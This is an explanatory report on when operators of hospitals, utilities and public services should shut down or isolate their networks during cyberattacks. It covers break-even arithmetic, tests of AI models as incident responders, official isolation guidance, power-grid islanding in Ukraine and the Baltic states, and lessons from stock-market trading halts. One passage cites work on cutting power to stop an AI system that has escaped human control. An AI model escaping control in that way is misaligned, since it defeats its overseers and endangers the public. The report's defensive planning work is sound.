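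These results support having thresholds, but they don't establish what the number should be for a hospital or a benefits office. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a doctoral thesis that builds on this work, notes that researchers had validated earlier "optimal" response systems only on paper or in simulation. Hammar's own tests used replicas of networks, which is better but still quite different from testing on a live public service.

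The more recent *ADAPTD* (Kim, Zhu and Dán, 2026) also lets the defender undo an action. It divides a network into parts and cuts a link between them when the expected loss from letting the attacker cross it exceeds the value of the connection plus the cost of changing the firewall. It restores the link if the defender later becomes less confident that an attacker is present. It reinstalls every computer only when further blocking would cost more than an unnecessary reinstallation.

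In their simulation, the small, reversible step of cutting one of the links is worthwhile once the defender is about 13% sure that the attacker is ready to cross it. Keeping the link cut is worthwhile down to about 9%, because the defender has already made the firewall change. In 200 simulated runs, the version of the system that Kim and colleagues recommend ordered an unnecessary reinstallation in 5.5% of cases without an attack. Under attack, combining the link cut with reinstallation cost about 9% less than reinstalling alone.

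*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) compares waiting, defending and resetting the system as responses to an attack. Waiting is best when defending and resetting are both expensive. Against slow attacks, an operator with a reliable way to reset usually does better to repair the damage afterwards than to defend constantly or reset early. The case for waiting weakens to the extent that AI makes attacks faster.

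Operators also have to weigh speed against accuracy. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation of 73 attack cases over two days. People who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. An AI that isolated a suspect user or machine whenever it was at least 80% confident was faster, with a median of 8.9 minutes, but contained only 17 because it dismissed some real attacks as harmless. Two of its 16 daily actions were against innocent users or machines.

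Which policy is better depends on how fast e falls. If e halves every 30 minutes, the human reviewers avert more harm, equivalent to stopping about 16 attacks instantly, compared with 14 for the AI. If e halves every 15 minutes, the AI averts more, with about 11 compared with 8 for the reviewers. The two policies do equally well when e halves roughly every 22 minutes. These estimates are rough because they treat every case as if it took the median time and ignore the harm from the AI's mistakes.

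Tests of AI models as incident responders show the same trade-off between acting early and avoiding false alarms. In *OpenSec* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 began containment 27% of the way through the episode. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until 70% and had the lowest false positive rate, though that was still 45%. Newer models have since replaced both. For physical control systems, a theorem in *OT-DETECT* (2026) (OT here means optimal transport, a mathematical method) shows that raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the time within which the system is guaranteed to detect an attack.

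An operator can use the time it spends waiting to gather better evidence. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes an AI planner that holds back whenever its proposed actions do not fit its own predictions. It then seeks outside feedback, for instance by trying the actions in a digital twin, a working copy of the network. Such a test is worthwhile if it improves the evidence faster than e falls.

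### When a shutdown cannot help

In some attacks e is close to zero from the start, and no level of certainty justifies a shutdown.

The most common case is probably theft that has already finished. Few attacks involve only theft, though, so it helps to split L into parts. Suppose £200 million of the £600 million loss comes from stolen data and £400 million from encrypted machines. If the intruder already has the data, e can be at most 67%, and if the intruder wanted only the data, e is zero.

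Another case is damage that the intruder has set to run locally. Malicious software with a timer needs no further instructions, so isolating the machine does not stop it. Some malware can also spread without remote control. Kim and colleagues cite Stuxnet, which damaged nuclear facilities, as an example. Switching the machines off does stop the timer or the spread, but the program may resume at restart unless somebody has removed it. If it resumes, the shutdown has only postponed the loss, so the operator should count in e only what it expects to avert for good.

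Isolation also fails when the intruder is already inside the part being isolated. Kim and colleagues give an example in which malware enters an outer network on a USB drive and works its way inwards. The office network detects it, and the defenders block all traffic from the office and outer networks. By then the malware has moved on from both networks, and it goes on to compromise an electricity substation's network. An earlier block could have protected the substation. Isolating the substation itself might even have made things worse by shutting the defenders out.

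Finally, the operator may be switching off the wrong thing, such as the office network when the intruder is working through cloud accounts.

These cases are hard to recognise in the first minutes. An alert about a large outgoing file transfer could mean that the theft has finished or that more transfers will follow. An operator that cannot tell should average e across the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. If it thinks there is an even chance that the intruder has already finished, and e would otherwise be 70%, then e is 35% and the break-even in the worked example doubles to 50%.

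### When the cost includes lives

In a hospital, C includes harm to patients. Switching off patient records or laboratory links delays treatment, and some delays are fatal. In June 2024 criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one factor in a patient's death. A hospital that switched off the same systems itself would expose its patients to the same risk.

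The rule works in any unit if C and L use the same one, so a hospital can apply it to deaths. Suppose a 48-hour shutdown would cause two deaths on average, an unchecked attack that disabled the hospital for weeks would cause twelve, and a shutdown would avert 70% of those twelve. The break-even probability is 2 / 8.4, or about 24%. If the shutdown would cause five deaths instead, the break-even probability is about 60%.

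If the same hospital's break-even in money is 25%, a shutdown at any belief between 25% and 60% would, on average, save money but cause more deaths than it prevented. Converting deaths into money hides this conflict. At £2 million a death, roughly the value that British transport planners use, the five deaths add £10 million to C and the twelve add £24 million to L. The combined break-even is about 27%, close to the 25% for money alone. A hospital should therefore calculate the two break-evens separately, and decide in advance that it will not shut down below the break-even for deaths.

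Deaths caused by an attack also count in this decision. Refusing to shut down is not automatically the cautious choice, because a hospital that never disconnects anything may lose all its systems for a month. The best option is usually to reduce the harm a shutdown causes by keeping emergency care running.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers a far more extreme measure, shutting down power and other critical infrastructure to stop an AI system that has escaped human control. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence first, because the shutdown would probably disrupt medical, food and water supplies for billions of people, but adds that such confidence may not come quickly. Hospitals face the same difficulty on a much smaller scale, because they may have the least time to collect evidence for the shutdowns that require the strongest evidence.

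### Which inputs an operator can estimate

C is the easiest to estimate because operators have records of earlier outages and planned maintenance, but the cost per hour is rarely constant. At the DWP, for example, it would rise once the payments cleared in advance had run out. The length of the outage is much less certain, as is the cost of restarting if the operator has never rehearsed a restart.

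Operators also tend to count only the harm to themselves. Colonial Pipeline's shutdown, for instance, also left some drivers unable to buy fuel. An operator that leaves out the public's share of C will shut down too readily. If it leaves out the public's share of L, such as the harm to people whose data the intruder steals, it will wait too long.

L is harder to estimate, so a range is better than a single figure. If the loss in the worked example could be from £300 million to £1,200 million, the break-even runs from 50% down to 13%. Very rare, very large losses are the hardest to include, and Hossain and Calboreanu acknowledge that their model may understate catastrophic incidents. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing £600 million as equal to a certain loss of £6 million. An operator that could not survive the larger loss may reasonably shut down at a probability below the break-even,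 for the same reason that people buy insurance.

Operators cannot measure e during an attack and can rarely work it out afterwards. The best they can do is hire testers to attack the network, time how long they take to reach the critical systems, and see how much a practice shutdown would have saved. The result describes only those testers on that day, and a newer AI tool may be faster.

Estimates of p come mostly from alerts, which are a poor guide when real attacks are rare. The estimates also go out of date. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li et al., 2025) points out that alert patterns change with a service's load and configuration. A rule fitted to last year's network may therefore miss attacks or overreact to harmless alerts.

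Because e and p are so uncertain, an operator should do most of the arithmetic before any attack. It can work out C, set a range for L, and calculate the break-even for several values of e and several delays. During the attack, staff then only have to compare their belief with the resulting range. If the break-even ranges from 13% to 50%, a belief of 60% is enough to shut down and a belief of 5% is not. At 30% the answer depends on guesses about L, so the sensible course is to take the next mildest measure immediately and keep investigating.

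## Choosing what to disconnect and running while cut off

A shutdown does less damage if the essential part of the service keeps running. In the worked example, this lowered the break-even probability from 25% to 7%. An operator can do this only if it has already worked out which systems are essential and where it can disconnect them from everything else. The most detailed official advice on this is *CI Fortify*, which the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published on 28 July 2026 with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand.

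The guide covers operational technology (OT) and was written mainly for a crisis or war in which a hostile state attacks power and water supplies. The Australian Signals Directorate's notice announcing the guide, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, also lists advanced AI among the reasons for it. Most of the method would also suit a benefits office or a hospital.

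The agencies expect long isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) set Australian operators a target of maintaining critical services for three months while cut off from other networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) refers to isolation lasting "weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reported in May. The British and Canadian shutdowns of autumn 2026 lasted less than a week for the main services, so an operator concerned only about criminals could reasonably plan for less than three months. It should still plan for more than a few days, since M&S went 46 days without online clothing sales.

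### Finding the vital systems and their connections

Planning starts with a list of the minimum systems the operator needs to deliver the critical service. It is usually much shorter than the list of systems people would like to keep. For a benefits department, the minimum might be the records of who is owed what and the link to the banks. It would probably not include the website where claimants read their messages.

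Next the operator identifies its critical customers, such as hospitals, military bases and other utilities, and sets a delivery target for them, for instance in megawatts or litres of water a day. How much this helps depends on the industry. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that an energy company with reduced capacity can choose to supply one customer over another, but that water systems aren't designed to work that way. A water company may therefore have to set its target for a whole district, even if it is worried about only one hospital there.

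The operator then groups its machines by how critical they are and how exposed to attack, and records every connection into the vital group. These include easily forgotten ones, such as a supplier's emergency login, a radio link to a remote site or a mobile modem. The agencies want each record to show who owns the connection, what information it carries, how long the service can do without it, and whom to phone at the other end. An incomplete record is dangerous because an intruder needs only one connection that nobody cut. The intruder in the internet provider's case built a relay through a neighbouring machine to have such a connection.

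Many operators are far from isolating their OT networks. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports this figure from research by the security company Forescout, which also found that OT and medical devices often share a network segment with ordinary office equipment. Forescout sells products for this problem, and its figure may not represent all operators. A low figure is still plausible, because companies connected these systems to save money and have had little reason to separate them again.

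### Cutting in stages

The agencies advise operators to cut connections in stages as the threat grows, and illustrate this with a fictitious electricity transmission company. Its stages are:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the OT. They normally get there through an intermediate computer on the office network.
2. Stop staff on the company's own premises from reaching the OT remotely, for example from their office desks.
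3. Cut all connections between the OT and other systems.
4. Cut the less important connections to the OT of other organisations, such as neighbouring grid companies.
5. Isolate the OT and vital systems completely.

The early stages cause little disruption. In the first two, engineers have to travel to a control room or substation to do work they would otherwise do from a laptop. The third probably stops meter readings from reaching the billing system. The fifth is much more serious, because the company presumably also loses its data link to the system operator, the body that tells power stations how much to generate. Staff would then have to exchange instructions by phone. The agencies advise operators to work through such consequences beforehand with the organisations at the other end of these links.

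Disconnecting in stages suits a threat that builds up over days, such as a diplomatic crisis, better than a fast intrusion. Suppose the company needs ten minutes to approve and carry out each stage. It would complete the fifth after 50 minutes, while CrowdStrike puts the average breakout time at 29 minutes. Staff therefore need permission to skip stages. The agencies also want trigger criteria for each stage set in advance, which fits Hammar and Stadler's finding that each action has its own threshold.

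Some operators can cut more selectively. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes three strategies. A site with few internal controls can only remove all its external connections. A better-organised site can cut off a single service or supplier, such as a maintenance company that attackers have compromised, and leave the others connected. A site with hardware that enforces the direction of traffic can isolate itself but keep a few trusted flows. This hardware is usually a data diode, which physically lets data travel only one way, so a plant can send out its readings but cannot receive commands through it.

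The NCSC advises operators with many sites to decide in advance which data flows to exempt from disconnection, especially if losing one could create unsafe conditions or harm the country as a whole. Exemptions are sensible, but each one gives attackers a possible way in unless hardware protects it.

### Physical and administrative isolation

An operator can cut a connection by unplugging a cable or by changing a setting. Before an operator can physically isolate a vital network, that network must share no switches, routers or computers with any other. Its backup generators must also be impossible to control from less critical networks.

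Administrative isolation relies on settings in shared equipment. A common example is the virtual local area network (VLAN), which divides the machines on one physical switch into groups that cannot normally communicate. Other settings block particular addresses or discard traffic on particular routes. These settings are quick and easy to change, which matters in a fast attack. But an intruder who gains control of the equipment can change them back, and a technician can do so by accident. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls such controls "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a temporary step.

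Physical separation is often impractical for an organisation spread over a large area. A water company with 300 pumping stations may rely on a phone company's lines to reach them. The agencies recommend treating the phone company's network as hostile and using strong encryption on a dedicated device at each end. This stops an intruder on the phone network from reading or altering the traffic. It doesn't keep a station connected if the line fails, so the company also needs to know what each station will do without instructions.

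Other organisations deliver their service over the internet, so isolating it completely would stop it. The agencies advise them to strengthen their network boundary and practise rebuilding their vital systems quickly. A tight boundary also makes disconnection easier. Patrick Miller, in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), argues that operators who cannot install fixes as fast as AI-assisted attackers exploit flaws should put their control systems behind one managed entry point. Operators then have only one connection to close, though it also becomes an obvious target.

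### Hidden dependencies

Isolation can fail even when every cable is disconnected, because vital systems may depend on something outside the isolated network. The agencies list shared services that often cause this problem. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's summary of the American advice, adds the servers that check software licences. The effects and timings below are typical but vary with the equipment.

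| Shared service | What happens without it | When staff notice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (checks logins) | People and programs cannot log in, except where a machine remembers earlier logins | Minutes to days |
| Name lookup (turns a machine's name into its network address) | Programs cannot find each other | Minutes to hours |
| Storage and shared host computers | Programs stop | At once |
| Certificates (prove a machine's identity) | Machines refuse each other's connections | When a certificate expires, perhaps months later |
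| Time | Logs and readings no longer match, then logins fail | Weeks to months |
| Licence servers | Software refuses to start or stops working | Days to weeks |
| Backups | Nothing, until somebody needs to restore a file | At the worst moment |

The remedy is to put a local copy of each service inside the island. The operator also needs local stocks of spare parts, fuel and chemicals, because in a widespread crisis many operators would be calling the same suppliers and repair firms at once.

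Testing one system at a time can miss a dependency. Suppose a control room and a substation both use a login server in the company's head office. If engineers cut only one site's link to head office, the test succeeds because that site can still reach the server through the other. A real isolation cuts both links, and then nobody can log in at either site. The agencies therefore recommend periodic tests that isolate all the vital systems together. They also recommend keeping a printed copy of the plan in case the computer that stores it is unreachable.

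### How a grid island survives

Power engineers have studied isolation for much longer and can calculate whether an island will survive its first seconds. Electricity supply and demand must match at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down. The grid's frequency, 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe, falls with them. The initial rate of fall is

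rate = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power shortfall, and S is the combined rated capacity of the spinning machines. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply that capacity. On a 50 Hz grid with a shortfall of 10% of S and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the rate is 50 × 0.1 / 8, or 0.625 Hz per second.

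The formula follows from the stored energy. Suppose the machines have a capacity of 1,000 megawatts (MW), so they store 4,000 megawatt-seconds. A 100 MW shortfall uses up 2.5% of that energy every second. Rotational energy rises with the square of speed, so losing 2.5% of it slows the machines by about 1.25%, which is about 0.625 Hz on a 50 Hz grid.

If nothing responded, this island's frequency would fall to 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds and 47.5 Hz in four. Below about 47.5 Hz, European power stations may disconnect to protect themselves, which would deepen the shortfall and could black out the island. Many power stations need several seconds or longer to raise their output, and no human could make a decision in time.

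Grids use automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. Relays in substations open switches when the grid's frequency drops below a set level, without needing an instruction. EU rules for continental Europe require at least 5% of demand to be disconnected at 49 Hz, with further steps bringing the total to about 45% by 48 Hz.

Suppose the island's demand is 1,000 MW and its power stations supply 900 MW. At 49 Hz, the first step disconnects 50 MW of demand, which halves the shortfall and the rate at which the frequency falls. If the next step disconnects another 50 MW at 48.8 Hz, supply matches demand about 2.2 seconds after the island formed, ignoring the short delay in the switches. A tenth of the demand is disconnected, but the frequency has stopped falling, and operators can start more generators to bring it back to 50 Hz.

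Planners can make this easier by choosing where to cut. Whatever power was flowing across the boundary becomes the island's shortfall or surplus as soon as the lines open. If planners move the boundary to include another 80 MW of generation, this island's shortfall drops from 100 MW to 20 MW. The frequency falls at only about 0.12 Hz per second, which gives the power stations around eight seconds to respond before any customer loses supply. So planners look for a boundary where the lines carry little power and the generators inside can adjust their output quickly. It also helps to include a power station capable of a black start, in case the island fails anyway.

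Planners also decide which customers to disconnect. They spread the cuts across regions and try to avoid the lines that serve hospitals. They have to watch for neighbourhoods with many solar panels, because disconnecting such a neighbourhood on a sunny day removes supply as well as demand.

### Ukraine in 2022 and the Baltic states in 2025

Two planned islandings of whole countries show what preparation can achieve. Both were steps towards joining the continental European grid, in which every generator runs at the same frequency. According to *Synchronisation of Ukraine's and Moldova's Grids with the European Electricity System*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, that grid serves about 400 million customers, and its shared frequency makes it more resistant to local failures. A country that leaves one such grid loses that protection until it joins another.

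On 24 February 2022 Ukraine's grid operator, Ukrenergo, disconnected from Russia and Belarus. It planned to run the grid alone until 27 February as a test before joining the European grid, according to *Ukrainian energy system joins unified European electricity system ENTSO-E*, by the law firm CMS. Russia invaded within hours of the disconnection (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, *Ukraine's Power Network Integration with EU ENTSO-E*). Ukrenergo completed the tests anyway, decided not to reconnect to Russia and Belarus, and asked for an emergency connection to Europe, which it got on 16 March. The grid had run in isolation for 20 days instead of the planned three, and during that time Russian forces captured the country's largest nuclear power station.

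Ukraine had prepared for years, investing more than €700 million in power infrastructure, IT and cybersecurity over the previous six, according to iclub.energy's *Ukrainian power system is fully synchronised with the European power network ENTSO-E*. Europe's grid operators had been studying the connection since 2017. In *Continental Europe successful synchronisation with Ukraine and Moldova power systems* (2022), their association, ENTSO-E, credits those studies for the speed of the emergency connection. Ukraine also had plenty of its own generation, over half of it normally nuclear. The war reduced electricity demand by roughly a third, which made shortages less likely. It is therefore hard to say how the isolated grid would have coped with normal demand for 20 days.

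Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the Russian-controlled grid on the morning of 8 February 2025. They ran as a joint island for about 29 hours while their operators tested whether they could control frequency and voltage alone, then joined the continental grid the following afternoon.

They had also spent years preparing, in a programme that cost about €1.6 billion, most of it from the EU. They installed synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that generate no power but add inertia. In the 1,000 MW example, halving H from 4 seconds to 2 would make frequency fall twice as fast, at 1.25 Hz per second, leaving less than a second before load shedding starts. Lithuania had also practised isolation on its own in April 2023. Undersea cables from Finland and Sweden could carry power into the Baltic island without tying the frequencies together. One of the two Finnish cables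 had been out of service since December, but the operators went ahead on schedule.

These islandings were much easier than isolating a network during an attack, because the operators chose the hour, had their staff in place and had told neighbouring countries what to expect. The cases show that a well-prepared island can work, and Ukraine's case shows that one can last much longer than planned. They provide little evidence about islands that form unexpectedly, which often collapse.

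### What carries over to computer networks

An isolated network also has to balance demand with what it can supply, but the scarce resource is often people. Suppose 2,000 automatic messages cross the boundary on a normal day and a person needs three minutes to handle each by hand. That is 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 people on eight-hour shifts, until the network reconnects. As with load shedding, the organization can decide in advance which messages to drop. If only 400 matter to the critical service, three people can handle them.

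A disconnected network also needs its own login, name lookup and time services, just as a grid island needs generators inside its boundary. In both grid cases, operators disconnected entire countries and ran their grids alone before the final connection, which supports testing the whole disconnection.

Computer networks have no equivalent of a power grid's frequency. A grid operator can tell from that one number whether supply and demand match across the whole island, and automatic relays can act on it. A computer network can send out wrong payments while all its machines and links are working.

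Operators of a grid island can also tell within seconds or minutes whether its power is in balance, while a network may look healthy for weeks before a hidden dependency fails. For example, Windows logins in many company networks fail by default when two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes. If two machines lost their common time source and drifted apart by 3.5 seconds a day, they would reach that limit after about 86 days, which is just inside the Australian three-month target but too late for a weekend test to reveal the problem.

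Operators of an isolated network can compare the service they deliver with the target they set for critical customers, and keep a calendar of when certificates and licences expire. They also have to check that the network is still isolated, because somebody may plug in a modem to get a job done. The agencies recommend regular automatic attempts to connect into and out of the network, with an alert if any succeeds.

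Long isolation also has risks. The isolated machines miss security updates, and outside experts can no longer monitor them. Staff start carrying data in on USB drives, and the machines that scan those drives for malicious software may be out of date.

### When the intruder is already inside

Isolation protects vital systems from intruders outside the boundary, but it may do little against one who has already crossed it. Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, says that attackers often get in through trusted connections or stolen passwords well before any crisis response begins, and that without control inside the network, "isolation on its own is not enough" (Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*). Xage sells such controls, but his point is sound, and CISA itself tells operators to assume that attackers will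 have some access to their OT. Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, says the initiative is about what to do when cybersecurity fails (DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios*, 2026).

Isolation still stops an intruder who is already inside the network from sending commands in or copying data out, and it may do more against an AI-enabled attack. Miller's article reports that the NCSC found the new attack tools run on cheap open models or on resold access to commercial ones. If the AI model is running outside the victim's network, complete isolation separates it from the program it was directing inside. A small model might run on a server the intruder has captured, but few water plants have the hardware for a powerful one.

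Malicious code that needs no outside instructions will keep running after a system is disconnected, so the Australian plan pairs isolation with the ability to rebuild every vital system from scratch. The operator keeps spare equipment and tested offline backups, and can rebuild if it suspects that an intruder acted before the cut or left something behind to act later. Rebuilding takes much longer than disconnecting, so it limits how long the damage lasts more than how severe it is.

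Dividing the network inside the island limits how far an intruder can go. Suppose 200 control machines share one undivided network and an intruder holds one of them. Cutting the outer boundary still leaves the other 199 exposed. If the operator has split the machines into ten zones of 20, it can also close the internal boundaries, leaving only 19 exposed. The NCSC recommends going further where possible, for example by letting a sensor communicate only with its own controller. In its warning about AI attack tools, which Miller also summarises, the NCSC says that undivided networks and accounts with too many permissions make an attack much easier for an AI agent once it is inside.

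Operators can guard against the worst outcomes with protections that no intruder can reach through a network. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, an essay from the Idaho National Laboratory, Steffenson recommends redesigning critical systems so that the most catastrophic failures are out of digital reach, without disconnecting everything. For instance, a mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high works the same no matter who controls the computers.

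Smaller zones contain an intruder better but are harder to keep running, as they are in a power grid split into islands. If a 50 MW generator fails in an island with 1,000 MW of spinning capacity and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency initially falls by about 0.3 Hz per second. In an island with 200 MW, it falls five times as fast. Each zone of a network needs its own logins, name lookup and trained staff, or it will stop working soon after the internal boundaries close. An operator that cannot afford ten self-sufficient zones might reasonably build two, with the safety systems in one and everything else in the other.

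## Setting the trigger, and what trading halts teach about it

An operator that has worked out its break-even range and isolation stages still has to choose a trigger. This is a condition, set in advance, that starts a shutdown or calls for a decision on one. Stock exchanges have set similar conditions for halting trading for decades and have had to rewrite them several times, mostly after they took effect too early or not at all.

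American rules on trading halts grew out of the crash of October 1987. On 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell almost 23%. By the middle of the next day, sellers so outnumbered buyers that exchanges were halting one stock after another without coordinating. A presidential task force concluded that it was far better to design halts beforehand than to rely on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The same argument supports preparing a self-shutdown. The exchanges adopted coordinated halts in October 1988, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and securities markets. The 2010 crash it examines did not trigger those halts, which had been much revised by then.

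### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Prices had been falling all day on news about European government debt. Buyers were already leaving the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and was then worth about $55,000. Waiting buy orders had shrunk from $6.0 billion to $2.7 billion, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a timeline by the trade association SIFMA. The rest of this account comes mainly from the regulators' final report, dated 30 September 2010 on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

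At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold large positions for long, so they soon began selling too, often to each other. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded about 140,000 contracts, a third of the total, but reduced their holdings by only about 2,000.

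This back-and-forth raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but in those minutes it came mostly from traders passing the same contracts around. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

At 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. The last six points of the drop took five thousandths of a second, as stop orders were triggered. A stop order sells automatically once the price falls to a set level, so each sale can trigger the next. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, has a safeguard called Stop Logic that pauses trading if the waiting stop orders would push the price more than six points. It paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change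 or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day, and the price steadied and began to rise.

Individual stocks were still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, people made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a cent. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

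Many of the missing buyers were firms that normally stand ready to buy but had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were right and how much risk the firm was carrying. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together they removed buyers from hundreds of stocks at once. In some stocks, stop orders sold at absurd prices, such as a cent, because the only bids left were stub quotes, which firms post to satisfy a rule requiring them to quote.

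The exchanges' own pauses also differed. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in stocks that moved sharply, while other exchanges kept trading them, and orders went there instead. The staffs heard arguments that this had driven buyers away and arguments that it had brought them back, and they did not take a side in their preliminary report.

### Why the market-wide halt did not fire

The rule in force that day temporarily halted all trading if the Dow fell 10% in a day. At its lowest point the Dow was 9.2% below the previous close. Falling another percentage point would not have halted trading, because the 10% level stopped applying at 2:30 p.m. and the next level was 20%. Regulators had added this exemption in 1998 so that a late fall would not prevent a normal close.

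The rule also measured the wrong thing for this crash. It was based only on the day's total loss, so it treated a five-minute collapse the same as a five-hour decline. The Dow had lost about 4% by 2:40, and the sudden drop that followed was a little over 5%. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, wrongly combines the two figures when it describes a fall of over 9% in five minutes.

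### Disputes over the cause

The regulators' account starts with the large sale. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the seller, the asset manager Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades had been disruptive. The firm had made hedging sales of similar size before. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the firm's selling program never sent orders that would sell immediately at whatever price was available, but the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half of its orders were of that kind. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

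Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, studied every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, with the account behind each one. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell, which is evidence against the popular story that they fled, at least in the futures market. But even on normal days these traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, so they had never softened price falls. Slower market makers, who usually buy when prices fall, did change their behaviour. Together, the two groups never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could absorb only a small part of the 75,000-contract sale.

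In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing and cancelling large sell orders to move the E-mini's price, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, the legal term for placing orders one intends to cancel. Few researchers think his orders alone caused the crash, and his program had stopped a few minutes before the price reached its low.

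Whether the five-second pause ended the fall matters more for trigger design. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, said the pause let buyers return and led to the rally, and urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere. CME was praising its own safeguard, and buyers might have come back anyway at such low prices. Still, almost no buy orders were left when the pause began, and the price started to rise within seconds of it. The stock exchanges had no common pause, and many of the worst trades there came in the next few minutes. The evidence favours CME's explanation, but it is a single case.

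### The rules since 2010

Regulators first introduced a trial halt for single stocks. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. The exchanges replaced this with the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which they filed in April 2011 and the SEC approved as a pilot in May 2012. It works in three steps:

1. The exchanges calculate a price band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, and for most smaller ones 10%. The bands are wider for very cheap shares and, for many stocks, just before the close. Nobody may trade outside the band.
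2. If sellers are offering shares at the bottom of the band and nobody takes them, a limit state begins. It lasts up to 15 seconds and ends early if buyers take all those shares or the sellers withdraw. The same applies in reverse at the top of the band.
3. If the limit state does not clear, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes and then reopens with an auction.

A mistyped order or a momentary lack of buyers should clear within 15 seconds. The pause is meant, in the SEC's words, "to accommodate more fundamental price moves". Under the 2010 trial, by contrast, one bad trade could halt a stock.

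New rules for market-wide trading halts took effect in 2013, based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. In the flash crash the S&P 500 fell about 8.6% at its lowest, so today's rules would have halted the market. The index fell by at least 7% on four days in March 2020.

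The daytime bands have changed little since. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate them. Night trading is new. Nam (2026), in *You can now trade stocks almost around the clock*, reports that Americans could trade shares 23 hours a day, five days a week, from 6 December 2026. Earlier that year the SEC approved bands for the overnight hours, after receiving no public comments on the proposal. They apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., and the exchange that lists a stock calculates them (FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*). EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange plans 20% limits for its night session. The exchanges' letter proposing the LULD Plan amendment describes the overnight bands as a first phase, during which the exchanges will collect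 data on night trading before designing something better.

### Design choices

A trigger can respond to a level or to a rate of change. The market-wide halt uses a level, and the single-stock band is close to using a rate, because its reference price follows the stock's price. Each type misses some cases. For example, a stock that fell steadily by 1% a minute would stay about 2.5% below its five-minute average and never touch a 5% band, though it would lose 45% in an hour. It would have to fall a little over 2% a minute to reach the band.

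An intruder who takes over one machine a day would likewise never set off a rule about new machines per hour. One who takes over 20 in ten minutes may do much of the damage before the count is accurate enough to set off a rule about totals, so operators need both kinds of rule.

A trigger also needs a reference value, which can become outdated. The 1988 rules were written in points on the Dow, and by 1997 the Dow had more than tripled. On 27 October 1997 a fall of 350 points, by then only 4.5%, halted trading for half an hour. Regulators then switched to percentages but converted them to points only once a quarter, which was still too slow for some markets. A 5% limit on index futures worked in much the same way, and between 1998 and 2007 the E-mini futures contract fell by 5% or more on six days but reached the limit on only two. The CFTC and SEC staffs thought the quarterly reset might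 explain the difference.

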